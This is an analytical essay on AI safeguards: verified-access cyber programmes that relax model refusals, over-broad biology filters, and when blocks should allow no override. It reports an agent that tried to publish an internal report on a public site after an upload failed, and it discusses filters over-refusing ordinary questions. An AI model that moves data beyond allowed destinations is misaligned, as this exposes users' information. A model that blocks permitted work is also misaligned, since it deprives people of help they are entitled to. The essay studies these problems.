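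OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested how many advanced requests each model would carry out, such as requests to combine several security flaws into an attack.

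| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference to these requests because the model still refused them. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for. A 95% completion rate is desirable only if the people making the requests are honest, so Red's safety depends heavily on the vetting and on what OpenAI notices afterwards.

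An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Approval doesn't by itself change how the models respond. OpenAI leaves the relaxed setting off in its Codex app until the user turns it on. Developers who connect to OpenAI's models through their own software used to get the highest level they were approved for unless they chose otherwise. With newer models, they get standard refusals unless they request a higher level of access.

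This makes the exit a deliberate choice, at least at first. But developers who use Codex from the command line can put `daybreak=true` in a settings file. The setting could then apply to later work for which nobody would have chosen it, like a saved rule for a coding agent.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, it now has three levels, and people don't need it for ordinary tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. Applicants describe their work and confirm that they follow the required security practices.

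In an email that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) said that it blocks ransomware development even for verified users. Users who think a block on permitted work was a mistake can appeal through a form, and staff review the case. Appealing is too slow for users to do it by reflex, and Anthropic can learn about false alarms that it could fix for everyone. However, an appeal doesn't help much during a cyberattack, when the defender needs an answer within minutes.

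### Who is left out

Figures on uptake are scarce. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures describe a plan rather than how many people had joined. Anthropic first offered its strongest model to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing, then announced wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

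Both programmes favour organizations over people who work alone. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* limits independent researchers, software maintainers and bug hunters to the "Defense" level. A company is easier to hold responsible than an individual, but a skilled independent researcher may need the same tools.

Vetting can also exclude people by mistake. OpenAI removed Blue access from some people because of an error in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check, and the programme isn't available in every region. People OpenAI wrongly turns away therefore still have a reason to look for a workaround, such as another company's model or one with its refusals removed.

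Verified users may also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations that had arranged for Anthropic not to store their data. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that users were angry because they feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI then said that users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse.

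Some monitoring is hard to avoid, because an identity check can't show what a person will do later or whether someone has stolen their account. As with audited dialogs, people can bypass a safeguard in return for letting someone check how they use the bypass. This arrangement is worse for users if the company can also profit from what it sees.

Another objection is that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," as Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief US. ArmorCode has verified access through Anthropic's programme. The objection is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but a weaker reason to drop the checks, because attackers who have to use older or less capable models are still at a disadvantage.

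### Blocked biology questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a filter redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that this broad filter let the company release the model while it worked on a more precise one.

The writer Cremieux objected in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that such a filter blocks questions about undergraduate coursework and people's own health. Verification is a poor remedy for these false alarms because a patient who wants to understand a blood test has no professional status to verify, and few people would go through an identity check for one question.

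Anthropic instead narrowed the filter. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85%. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or whether more dangerous requests now get through.

One useful way to design a block is to pass the request to a weaker model. Most people with an ordinary question still get an answer, so they have less reason to reword it or go elsewhere. This helps researchers less when they need the stronger model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable models still block professional biology and drug development. The company is setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

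### When to allow no override

A block without an override makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes by stopping harmless actions. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *o* the share of people who would override a real one, and *w* the share who would get around a block. *H* is the harm from a real danger, and *C* is what a false alarm costs someone who can't override it. If a workaround is as harmful as an override, the block is better when:

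*p* × (*o* − *w*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose 28% of people would override a real alarm if they could, and 8% would find a way around a block. If only 1% of alarms are real, a block is justified only when ignoring a real alarm does at least about 500 times as much harm as blocking someone over a false one. If half of alarms are real, it needs to do only five times as much harm.

Irreversible harm favours a block because it makes *H* large. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again, whereas a deleted file can be restored from a backup. On a well-run website, HSTS meets the conditions for a block because certificate errors should be rare and an intercepted password could do lasting damage.

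Coding agents have blocks of this kind too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and should never approve those covered by hard-deny rules. One of Anthropic's rules covers sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organizations can add their own. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

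The user can still get past a hard-deny block by switching to another mode or running the command personally. The rule is therefore absolute only for the agent, which can't change the classifier's decision by arguing. This seems sensible, since the user may know that the outside destination belongs to a business partner. The extra step also helps guard against overriding out of habit, because it differs from the usual click.

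The exit can become routine if the rule often blocks harmless work. At Gusto, the classifier denies at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of these fell under hard-deny rules. An engineer who regularly had to leave auto mode to send files to the same partner might eventually stay in bypass mode. Running the one command by hand is safer because the classifier still reviews everything else the agent does.
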